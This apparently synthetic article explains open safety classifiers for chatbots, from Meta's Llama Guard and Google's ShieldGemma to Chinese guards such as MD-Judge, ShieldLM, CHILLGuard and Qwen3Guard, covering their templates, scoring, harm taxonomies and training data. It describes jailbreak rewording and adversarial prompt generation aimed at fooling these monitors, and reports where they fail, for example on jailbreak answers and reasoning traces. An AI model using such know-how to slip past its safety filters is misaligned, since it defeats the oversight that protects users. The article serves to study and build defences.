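# Open safety classifiers shared between Western and Chinese AI developers, and how their harm categories differ

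## What a guard model does, and how Llama Guard and ShieldGemma work

A guard model is a classifier that labels the messages between a person and a chatbot as safe or harmful. It is usually a small language model, and it runs separately from the chatbot, so a company can test, tune or replace it without changing the chatbot. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024. Both have open weights, so anyone may download the model's parameters and run them under a licence. Chinese developers used and imitated these guards and then released their own, and companies and researchers outside China now run some of the Chinese ones.

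Every guard model comes with a harm taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories that its developers train it to detect. There is no single standard for these lists, and the categories depend partly on the laws and politics of the place where the developers work.

### Where the guard sits

A guard can check a conversation at two points. In prompt classification, it checks the user's message before it reaches the chatbot, and the application can block the message there. In response classification, it checks the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. An application can run both checks.

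NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* page, which carries Meta's description of its newest guard, explains the trade-off between filtering inputs and filtering outputs. Filtering the input stops harmful material before the chatbot produces anything. Filtering the output lets the chatbot handle a bad request well, for instance by declining it, and blocks the answer only if the answer itself is harmful. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the share of requests that went unanswered.

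*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) points out that a guard and the chatbot it protects can have different architectures and weights. A guard from one developer can therefore protect a chatbot from any other, in any country, provided it can handle the language being used.

Companies had automatic moderation before 2023, mostly for website comments. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists four shortcomings of the existing services from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft when used to moderate a chatbot. None treated checking users' messages and checking the chatbot's replies as different tasks, although users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them. Each service enforced a fixed set of rules. Developers could reach the services only over the internet, so they could not fine-tune the models (train them further on new examples). The models were also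 small.

### Llama Guard, step by step

Llama Guard is a language model that checks whether messages in a conversation are safe. For each check, the application fills in a text template and sends it to the model. Meta's developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, gives the full template. It begins with an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of one party, either the user or the "agent" (the chatbot), according to a list of categories. The numbered categories follow, each with a description of what is and is not acceptable. The conversation is next, between two plain-text markers. The template ends with instructions for the answer's format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

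Inan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. For a check on the user, the correct output is "safe", because the question is harmless. For a check on the chatbot, it is "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning in that example. The same model does both checks, with the template's instruction worded differently for each. The application must leave the chatbot's reply out of the conversation when checking the user, but include both messages when checking the reply, because an answer like "yes, easily" can't be understood without the question.

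The verdict can also serve as a score. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the first token of the output gives the verdict, and the probability of "unsafe" at that position measures how likely the model is to flag the message. A developer then picks the threshold above which messages are blocked. A message with a probability of 0.7 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but allowed at 0.8.

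A guard model needs so few of a language model's possible output tokens that Fedorov and colleagues removed most of them from their version of Llama Guard for mobile phones. It keeps 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the original vocabulary: the two verdicts, the numbers 1 to 14, and four pieces of punctuation and formatting. Together with other compression, this reduced the model to 440 megabytes.

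Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on a small dataset. They took opening user messages from a public dataset that Anthropic, another American AI company, had collected to study harmlessness. One of Meta's own Llama models wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, staff who specialise in provoking bad behaviour from AI systems, then labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and gave it a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs of prompt and response, with three quarters used for training and the rest for testing. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts, and suicide and self-harm for only 89. The team started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and trained it for a single pass over the data.

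The researchers wanted Llama Guard to judge a message by whatever list of categories was in the template, rather than memorise one list. In some training examples, they deleted categories that the message did not violate. In others, they deleted the categories it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A message about building a bomb, for example, was sometimes labelled "safe" because the list had no entry on weapons. They also shuffled the category numbers. This training matters for what other developers could later do with the model.

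### How researchers score a guard

Papers on guard models often use four measures, which a small example can define. Suppose a guard checks 1,000 messages, 70 of them harmful, and flags 80, of which 60 are harmful. It has then flagged 20 safe messages by mistake, missed 10 harmful ones and let 910 safe ones through.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that are harmful: 60 of 80, or 75%.
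- **Recall** is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags: 60 of 70, or about 86%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high: 2 × 0.75 × 0.857 / (0.75 + 0.857) = 0.80. Some papers print this as 80.
- **False positive rate** is the share of safe messages that the guard wrongly flags: 20 of 930, or about 2.2%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a guard that never flagged anything would still classify 930 of the 1,000 messages correctly, compared with 970 for this guard.

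A classifier that flags more prompts usually gains recall and loses precision. In Inan and colleagues' test of prompt classification, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.25, so it was usually right when it flagged a prompt but missed three quarters of those Meta's labellers considered harmful. GPT-4, with only written instructions, had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.95. Llama Guard had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.86. The balance between the two measures changes with the threshold for flagging, so researchers often summarise results across all thresholds in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect.

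Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how common harmful messages are in the test. Nearly half of the prompts in Meta's dataset were harmful, probably a much larger share than an ordinary chatbot receives. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's description of a later version, gives a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 for English responses. With the same recall and false positive rate on the 1,000 messages above, the model would flag about 65 harmful messages and 37 safe ones, a precision of about 64%.

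### From six categories to fourteen

The first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues drew this sample list from risks that developers commonly considered, and did not claim it was complete.

Llama Guard 2, released in 2024, had eleven harm categories. Guns and drugs no longer had separate categories and moved under non-violent crimes, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for that version. New categories included child exploitation, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice (medical, legal or financial). Llama Guard 3, released later that year, added defamation and elections, bringing the total to thirteen, which follow the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta also added a fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters,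 for chatbots that can run programs. According to the *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 3, only the version with 8 billion parameters, not the smaller one for phones, handles this last category properly.

Meta adopted the MLCommons list to make guards easier to compare. A guard does best on tests that follow its own rules, so guards with different rules cannot be compared fairly, and Meta hoped that other developers would adopt the list too. On Meta's internal English test of responses, F1 rose from 0.877 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.939 for Llama Guard 3, while the false positive rate fell from 0.081 to 0.040. Meta had added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse to the training data, to teach the guard not to flag them. Some of the new categories are hard for a classifier to judge, because whether a statement is defamatory, infringes a copyright or misstates a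 voting date depends on facts that may be newer than its training data. Meta recommends more complex systems where those categories matter a lot.

Llama Guard 4, released on 29 April 2025, keeps the fourteen categories but uses a different underlying model. It accepts text together with several images, while the earlier vision version accepted only one image. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to some of many specialised sub-networks. Meta removed the router and the specialised sub-networks, keeping only the sub-network that every token passes through. It then trained the resulting ordinary model, which has 12 billion parameters, on about three times as much text-only data as data with images.

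An F1 score means little outside the test that produced it, as Llama Guard 4's results show. For English responses, Meta reports a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%, which is 8 points above Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 therefore scored about 53% on this test, compared with 94% on the English test in its own model card. The newer figures give every category equal weight, and rare or fact-dependent categories probably lower the average. The 8-point improvement between versions is informative, but the gap between Llama Guard 3's two scores mostly reflects the different tests.

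Meta does not appear to have released a Llama Guard 5. In mid-2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* menu still listed Llama Guard 4 as the guard model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) mentions additional safety training inside the new chatbot but no new guard model. Older versions also remain in use. Mozilla.ai, which maintains open-source developer tools, supports Llama Guard 3 in its software. According to its *Llama Guard* page, it deliberately leaves out version 4 because that version has image-processing components.

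### ShieldGemma's yes-or-no question

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a template that asks Google's guard model a narrower question. It contains the message, one written guideline, and the question of whether the message violates that guideline. The guideline might be "No Hate Speech" with a one-sentence definition. The model's answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Like Llama Guard, ShieldGemma uses different wording for the user's message and the chatbot's reply.

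The score comes from the probabilities of those two words:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

The temperature T increases or reduces the difference between the two probabilities, and α moves the score towards one half. The researchers set T to 1 and α to 0 in their published tests, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

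Each question covers one guideline, so a developer checking for four types of harm asks four questions. Zeng and colleagues base the overall verdict on the highest score. Asking several questions takes more computation than Llama Guard's single pass, but it gives the developer a separate score for each harm, so they can be strict about one and lenient about another.

ShieldGemma targets sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. The training labels also covered violence and obscenity, but the ShieldGemma paper reports results by category only for those four targeted types. The models build on Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight language models, and have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Google intended the smallest for filtering live traffic and the larger ones for slower work, such as grading other models' answers.

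ShieldGemma's training data was mostly synthetic. Google's Gemini model received a topic, a type of harm, a kind of text and a place, and wrote a message based on them. Given "chef", "stereotype", "report", "hate speech" and "UK", it wrote a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. The full set had 134,000 items, including some rewritten variants and 14,000 examples from Anthropic's public data. The researchers selected a varied set of 15,000 for human labelling, mainly those on which an earlier Gemma model was least certain. Three people labelled each item, and the majority decided. That left 10,500 examples for training, a number chosen to match the first Llama Guard. To reduce bias, the team also added copies of examples with one identity term swapped for another, such as a different ethnicity, and kept the label unchanged.

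The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat the first Llama Guard, which was similar in size and used a similar amount of data, by an average of 10.8 points of AUPRC on two outside benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data was only in English and that the models may miss harm that is implicit in a particular culture. The second limit is serious for a guard used in different countries.

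According to Google's *Safer and Multimodal*, ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, is a 4-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 3 that checks images for sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence. It can screen images that users upload to a model or images that a generator produces. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page still offers the earlier text models alongside it and lists no newer version.

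| Model | Released | Built on | Harm categories | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2, 7B | 6 | Text |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | 8B Llama model | 11 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 14 | Text |
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B, 9B and 27B | 4 targeted, 6 in training | Text |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3, 4B | 3 | Images |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut to 12B | 14 | Text and images |

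### Technique and policy

A guard model combines a detection technique with a safety policy, and a developer can separate the two. The technique includes the template, the score from the first token, the recipe for producing training data, and the general ability to interpret a conversation that is learned in the weights. The policy consists of the harm taxonomy and the rules for what is allowed in each category. These rules matter as much as the categories themselves, since another developer could keep a category but set a different limit. Under criminal planning, for instance, Meta's rules for the first Llama Guard let a chatbot explain how crimes happen, as long as the explanation does not amount to a roadmap.

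Llama Guard and ShieldGemma work in much the same way, but their policies differ. Each is an existing language model fine-tuned on roughly 10,500 labelled examples, and each takes a probability from the first token it outputs. ShieldGemma's training labels covered profanity, for which Llama Guard has no category, and Llama Guard 3 covers elections and copyright, which ShieldGemma leaves out. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes a guard that returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a list of categories, as Llama Guard does. NVIDIA made it by fine-tuning Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 model, not Llama Guard, to follow its own policy of 23 categories.

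Test scores reflect both how well a model recognises harmful content and how closely its categories match the test's. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, with 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. The most lopsided result in Inan and colleagues' comparison is for guns and illegal weapons, where OpenAI's service scored 0.035 on prompts. OpenAI's taxonomy had no category for weapons, so nobody had trained the service to flag them, and the score is almost no evidence of how well it could recognise a question about guns.

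There is some evidence that training Llama Guard on Meta's rules helps it learn a different policy. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and a plain Llama 2 model on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages labelled under different rules. Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the ToxicChat data to match the plain model trained on all of it.

The separation is incomplete, though, because the policy is in the model's weights as well as in the template. A developer can rewrite the template for each request, but that doesn't erase what the model learned from thousands of examples that people labelled under Meta's or Google's rules. When Inan and colleagues replaced Meta's categories with OpenAI's in the template, the score on OpenAI's test set rose only from 0.837 to 0.847, perhaps because the two policies overlap and perhaps because the model was still partly applying the old one. The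 template's wording can also have unintended effects. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to how the developer words the safety principle.

How much of Meta's policy a developer in another country adopts depends on which parts of Llama Guard they use. A developer who runs the model with its default template adopts both Meta's technique and its policy. Fine-tuning the weights on new labels, as Inan and colleagues did with ToxicChat, keeps the technique but replaces at least part of the policy. A developer who copies only the template and scoring method, and trains a different base model on data labelled under local rules, need not adopt any of Meta's judgements about what is harmful.

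## How Western guard models and their methods were used in China

Chinese developers could run a Western guard model's weights, fine-tune them, reuse the data and methods behind the model, or use it only as a baseline for new models to beat. Chinese papers document the reuse of data and methods well, and they often use Llama Guard as a baseline. Llama Guard's weights have been available on a Chinese platform since July 2024, but it is much harder to tell who runs them.

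### Running the weights

Meta released Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. By 31 July, Proginn, a Chinese site for freelance programmers, had listed Llama Guard 3 with Meta's description and a link to a copy on ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models.

Baidu also offers the model through PaddleNLP, its open-source library for language models. The documentation reprints Meta's description, with the sample code rewritten for Baidu's own machine-learning framework. PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files* lists four weight files totaling about 15 gigabytes, so Baidu hosts the model itself as well as the instructions. OpenI, a Chinese code platform, has a copy of the instructions for Inan and colleagues' original Llama Guard, but users had to request those weights from Meta.

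The model also runs on Chinese hardware. *Llama-Guard-3-8B NPU 适配验证*, posted by ggg_0963 on the developer platform GitCode, describes running the ModelScope copy on Huawei's Ascend 910B2, an AI chip that competes with Nvidia's. The port dates from October 2025 or later, because it uses version 2.9 of the PyTorch library, which came out that month.

This port was tested on general tasks. The model had to name the capital of France, write a short program, translate a phrase and do a sum. It also answered 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, scoring 23.98% on the Ascend chip and 24.60% on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of those questions have four options, so both scores are about what guessing would produce. The tests show that Llama Guard 3 runs on Ascend chips, but they didn't measure whether it still recognises harmful messages there.

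The ModelScope listing, the PaddleNLP pages and the Ascend port show that people can get Llama Guard, but none of them names a product that uses it to filter messages. Companies don't have to disclose which filters they run, so some could be using it privately without any public record. The clearest evidence that people in China ran the weights comes from university papers that tested Llama Guard against new Chinese models.

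A Chinese company would have reason to hesitate before using Llama Guard 3, because Meta supports it in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, but not Chinese.

### What the Llama licence allows

The Llama 3.1 licence, which also covers Llama Guard 3, does not exclude Chinese users. In it, Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, modify and redistribute the model. Several conditions matter for Chinese users:

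- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. This affects Tencent, whose messaging app WeChat has over a billion users, but very few other companies.
- Users must obey trade-compliance laws. Meta's use policy also forbids military, nuclear and espionage uses.
- Anyone who distributes an AI model made or improved with Llama 3.1, or with its outputs, must start the model's name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama".
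- California law governs the agreement, and California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

If the developer followed the naming rule, an openly released Chinese guard fine-tuned from Llama Guard 3 should be easy to recognise.

Chinese law could be a further obstacle. China's 2023 Interim Measures regulate generative AI services, and providers of some public services must register with the authorities. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a filter that only labels text, and therefore whether a company would have to declare that it uses a foreign one.

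### Beaver-Dam came before Llama Guard

In July 2023, five months before Meta released Llama Guard, researchers at Peking University described a classifier for chatbot answers, known as Beaver-Dam. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents both the classifier and the data used to train it, a large set of questions and answers with safety labels.

Peking University's classifier judges a question and its answer together. Older moderation services scored each message separately, so they could reject a conversation because the user's question was alarming, even if the chatbot handled it well. Ji and colleagues instead asked whether the answer removed the risk in the question. If a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the chatbot replies that stealing is illegal and has serious consequences, the pair counts as safe. Llama Guard checks answers in a similar way, but Peking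 University's design cannot be a copy of Meta's.

Much of the raw material was Western, though. The questions came from data that Anthropic published in 2022 and from Safety-Prompts, a dataset by Chinese researchers. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot that Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. Ji and colleagues based their 14 harm categories mainly on earlier papers by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and New York University.

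The safety judgements on the answers were Chinese, made by more than 70 annotators following the Peking University group's guidelines. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 annotations for 99,734 question-answer pairs, because several people labelled each pair. The annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe about 82% of the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds could have narrowed the range of views in the data.

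The paper tested the classifier on answers from four chatbots to 140 hostile questions, ten for each category. GPT-4, given written instructions, agreed with the human annotators more closely than the new classifier did, so the classifier was not the best judge available in 2023. However, the next two Chinese guards both used the dataset.

### MD-Judge and ShieldLM

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, released MD-Judge in February 2024, two months after Llama Guard. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) wanted an automatic judge for *SALAD-Bench*, to grade chatbots' answers to about 21,000 harmful questions and to harder versions of some of them. The harder versions included jailbreaks, which reword or add to a question to get a chatbot to answer when it would normally refuse. Llama Guard did poorly on these, so the team made MD-Judge.

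MD-Judge follows the method of Llama Guard, which the researchers credit as their inspiration. They started from Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model by the French company Mistral, and fine-tuned it with a technique that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

Nearly all of the training material was Western too. Li and colleagues took question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and from two collections of real chatbot conversations compiled by American researchers, LMSYS-Chat and ToxicChat. GPT-4 labelled the answers to jailbreak questions as safe or unsafe. Three Western open-weight models then sorted the examples into categories. BeaverTails was the main Chinese contribution, and many of its questions came from Anthropic.

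Tsinghua University's ShieldLM, also from February 2024, departs further from Llama Guard. *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) objects that Meta trained Llama Guard on only a few policies and that the model gives no reasons for its verdicts.

The researchers first compared existing models' verdicts with the human labels on about 1,800 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails. GPT-4 matched the labels on 65.1% of the pairs, and Llama Guard 2 on 63.2%. The researchers then examined 50 of GPT-4's mismatches and concluded that 42% were controversial. In one kind of controversial case, a user expresses a prejudiced opinion and the chatbot changes the subject without correcting it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how strict the rules are.

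ShieldLM has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. When annotators chose it, they also wrote a strict rule that would make the answer unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. The training examples included one of these rules, which determined the correct verdict. A developer can then give the model a list of rules, and the model should apply the relevant one. To prepare it for long lists, Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant rules to about half of the training examples. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, has a similar middle label.

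The ShieldLM dataset has 14,387 question-answer pairs in Chinese and English. The English questions came from BeaverTails and the Chinese ones from Safety-Prompts. Human annotators labeled the pairs, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each label so that ShieldLM could learn to justify its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations followed the annotators' rules in 98.8% of cases.

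Later work at Peking University continued to mix Western material with Chinese labels. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) published about 265,000 question-answer pairs in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with answers from models in Meta's Llama family. Each harmful pair is rated minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professionals or the government to respond. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time. The researchers based these levels partly on American film ratings and disaster planning, and especially on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety requirements for increasingly capable models.

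### Fine-tuning, but from other models

MD-Judge started from Mistral-7B, and ShieldLM from Qwen-14B-Chat, a general-purpose chatbot by Alibaba. CHILLGuard, the 2026 guard described below, started from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. None of the three uses Llama Guard's weights. These are only three examples, though, and other developers in China may well have fine-tuned Llama Guard.

Fine-tuning Llama Guard could have saved Chinese developers some labelling, as it did when Inan and colleagues adapted it to ToxicChat. But that test was in English, and a guard model for Chinese users needs a base model that works well in Chinese.

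ShieldLM's results suggest that the base model matters a lot. On the team's test, about half of which is in Chinese, Qwen-14B-Chat judged 77.3% of answers correctly before fine-tuning. Llama Guard 2 scored 68.6%, although Meta had trained it for moderation. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the team also gave Qwen ShieldLM's instructions and rules. Still, Qwen was a strong Chinese starting point for a bilingual guard, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 89.3%.

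### How CHILLGuard combines Chinese and Western parts

CHILLGuard, from June 2026, is a guard model for Chinese text by researchers at Tsinghua, three other universities and a company in Shenzhen. Its developers, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), argue that most existing guards follow Western norms and miss harmful Chinese messages that rely on wordplay, euphemism or allusion. They drew their 31 harm categories from Chinese regulations but used Western models, websites and datasets to train the classifier.

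The team began with 20 keywords for each category and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to expand these to about 80 per category, or 2,480 in all. They then searched Quora, X and the Chinese social network Weibo for the keywords in Chinese and English, and collected about 480,000 texts.

The team turned these texts into realistic user prompts with a Mistral model that other developers had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The program picked a category and some keywords, retrieved the 100 most relevant texts and chose five at random. The model then made small changes to the texts so that they read like messages to a chatbot. The process produced 59,520 prompts.

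Yu and colleagues also obtained 46,742 user prompts from the live systems of what they call authoritative institutions. They kept 3,697 of these in the dataset and rewrote the rest into 109,312 new prompts, some harmless and some with disguised harmful meanings.

Four Chinese models, including Qwen3 and one by the Beijing company Zhipu, voted on whether each prompt was harmful, and the majority vote became the label. DeepSeek-V3.2, also a Chinese model, broke ties and chose the specific harm category. This process can make labels more consistent, but it also passes on any bias the models share.

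CHILLGuard's final training set has 405,007 samples, most of them from earlier guard projects. The largest source, with 213,315 samples, is the Chinese part of the data for PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages developed largely at Carnegie Mellon University. Another 70,908 came from the OpenGuardrails project. The PolyGuard data makes up about two thirds of the harmless training examples but only about a quarter of the harmful ones.

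| Source of CHILLGuard's training data | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, Chinese part | 179,184 | 34,131 | 213,315 |
| OpenGuardrails | 30,841 | 40,067 | 70,908 |
| Prompts made from web text | 17,670 | 23,250 | 40,920 |
| Rewritten user prompts | 43,251 | 34,100 | 77,351 |
| Original user prompts | 2,170 | 343 | 2,513 |

### CHILLGuard's training loop

The training method follows DuoGuard, a 2025 guard by researchers in the United States. One model, the generator, writes difficult prompts, and another, the classifier, learns to label them. The generator is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with little safety training, and the classifier is a Qwen3 model. The process has five steps:

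1. The researchers train a first classifier on the 405,007 samples.
2. The generator writes four variations of each sample. The researchers add these to the data and train a new classifier.
3. The new classifier labels the variations as safe or unsafe, and the generator rates their quality from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers fine-tune the generator to prefer variations that the classifier got wrong over ones it got right, with priority for well-written ones.
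5. The improved generator writes a new set of variations. The researchers combine these with the original samples and train the final classifier from scratch.

A weakness of this approach is that the classifier may disagree with a label because the label is wrong. For example, if the generator accidentally turns a harmful prompt into a harmless one, the classifier could correctly call it harmless and still appear wrong. The quality ratings may remove some of these cases, but the generator itself assigns those ratings.

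Step 4 uses a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a prompt x and an output y, DPO compares the probability that the model now gives y with the probability that the original model gave it:

r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. For each pair, the training minimises this loss:

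loss = −log σ(β × r(x, better) − β × r(x, worse))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better output becomes more likely relative to the worse one. A higher value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the original.

Ordinary DPO keeps β fixed. Yu and colleagues adjust it for each batch of 16 pairs, according to how well the generator already separates the better outputs from the worse ones:

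β_new = β × σ(average gap in this batch) / σ(running average gap)

The gap is the expression inside σ in the loss. The batch average leaves out the four most unusual pairs. Suppose β starts at 0.1, the running average gap is 0.2 and the average gap in an easy batch is 1.0. Then β rises to 0.1 × 0.731 / 0.550, or about 0.133, which stops the generator from changing too much on pairs it already handles. On a difficult batch β falls, so the generator can change more.

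The loop accounts for most of the improvement in the largest CHILLGuard model (8 billion parameters). On the researchers' own test, the first classifier scored an F1 of 78.87. Adding the first set of variations raised this to 84.42, and the full process with ordinary DPO reached 88.85. The adjustable β added less than one point, for a final score of 89.77. The adjustment helped the smallest model much more, raising its F1 from 72.57 to 82.72.

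The paper reports that CHILLGuard's F1 is 15.92% higher than that of the next best model, Qwen3Guard-8B. This is a relative increase, equal to 12.33 points over Qwen3Guard's score of 77.44 in its strict mode, which counts controversial messages as unsafe.

Yu and colleagues created both the test and the model, which probably favours CHILLGuard. None of the test's 51,745 prompts appear in the training data, but the same methods produced both sets. Only 1,184 of the test prompts are unmodified messages from real users. Nearly 62% are rewritten prompts of the kind that CHILLGuard was trained on and Qwen3Guard was not. The first CHILLGuard classifier, which had not yet gone through the loop, was only 1.4 points ahead of Qwen3Guard.

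### Llama Guard as a baseline

All three Chinese guards in the next table beat Llama Guard in tests by their own developers. The table also shows a test of each guard by other researchers. Where a paper tested several versions of Llama Guard, the table gives the highest of their scores.

| Chinese guard | Developers' own test | Llama Guard on that test | Test by other researchers | Llama Guard on that test |
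|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 81.8 (F1) | 58.5 | HarmBench: 83.7 (accuracy) | 64.6 |
| ShieldLM | 89.3 (accuracy) | 68.6 | Anthropic's red-team data: 85.0 (accuracy) | 72.5 |
| CHILLGuard-8B | 89.8 (F1) | 50.7 | ChineseSafe: 77.4 (F1) | 59.0 |

The Chinese guards still have a clear lead on tests by other researchers, but by a smaller margin. CHILLGuard's lead falls from about 39 points to 18. ShieldLM's result on Anthropic's data is not fully independent, because the model's English training questions came from BeaverTails, which had taken questions from the same dataset.

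Some of the largest gaps come from tests that Llama Guard's developers had not prepared it for. On answers to jailbreak questions, the first Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.085, compared with 0.873 for MD-Judge, which the Shanghai team had trained on such examples. GPT-4 scored 0.827 without special training, so a general model could do the task.

In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the first four generations of Llama Guard on reasoning traces, the text that some models write while they work through a problem. A trace can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is harmless. For the American model Grok-3, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 44.7 on final answers and 29.3 on traces. The researchers then trained their own guard on 7,000 examples, using categories that map onto Llama Guard's. Most of the labels came from a vote between models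 from Alibaba, Mistral and Google. The new guard scored 91.8 on the researchers' own benchmark. Meta designed Llama Guard to check prompts and answers, so its low scores on traces mostly show a need for a different kind of guard.

The gap was narrower when the tasks were more alike. In Ji and colleagues' test on PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.87, and their own classifier scored 0.93. Their classifier mistakenly flagged 7.7% of safe answers, compared with 10.7% for Llama Guard 2.

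In the CHILLGuard paper, Llama Guard 3 outperformed CHILLGuard-8B when Yu and colleagues tested the models on Chinese versions of three sets of chatbot responses. Its average F1 was 83.27, against 79.16 for CHILLGuard-8B. CHILLGuard's developers had focused on user prompts, which may explain part of this result. Llama Guard 3 can evidently judge a good deal of Chinese text, even though Meta does not list Chinese as a supported language, so language alone can't explain its F1 of 44.53 on CHILLGuard's own test. The disguised wording of many prompts probably lowered that score, as did harm categories that Meta had never trained the model to detect.

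## How Qwen3Guard is built

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in two variants on 23 September 2025. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a whole prompt or response and writes out a verdict, as Llama Guard does. Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a response token by token while the chatbot is still writing it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of each with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and support for 119 languages and dialects.

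Qwen3Guard has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence and copyright notices. The licence has no limit on user numbers and no rule about naming, so a company can build the models into a product with fewer conditions than Meta sets for Llama Guard. Alibaba also sells access to a hosted version through a guardrail service on Alibaba Cloud. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models, directs business customers to this service in its launch post.

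### What comes from Llama Guard and WildGuard

Qwen3Guard-Gen's template closely resembles the one Inan and colleagues wrote for Llama Guard. Both use the same plain-text markers and instruct the model to give a "safety assessment" of one party's messages, with the verdict and the categories on separate lines.

Qwen3Guard's template lists only the names of the harm categories, so the model must rely on the definitions it learned in training. Llama Guard's template also describes what is and is not acceptable in each category. Inan and colleagues deleted categories from some of Llama Guard's training examples so that it would follow whatever list it received. Zhao and colleagues describe no such step for Qwen3Guard.

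Another feature, refusal detection, comes from WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a single model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses, and refusals by the chatbot. Qwen3Guard-Gen does all three, and reports refusals on a third line of its output. A safety verdict alone would not show that a chatbot is useless because it refuses everything. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard detects refusals about as well as WildGuard, with an F1 of 94.6 against 93.3 on one test and 90.2 against 88.6 on another.

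Qwen3Guard has nine harm categories. Eight, including one for politically sensitive topics, apply to both prompts and responses, and the ninth, for jailbreaks, applies only to prompts. The main novelties are the automatic method for creating the "controversial" label and the training method for the streaming variant.

### Training data

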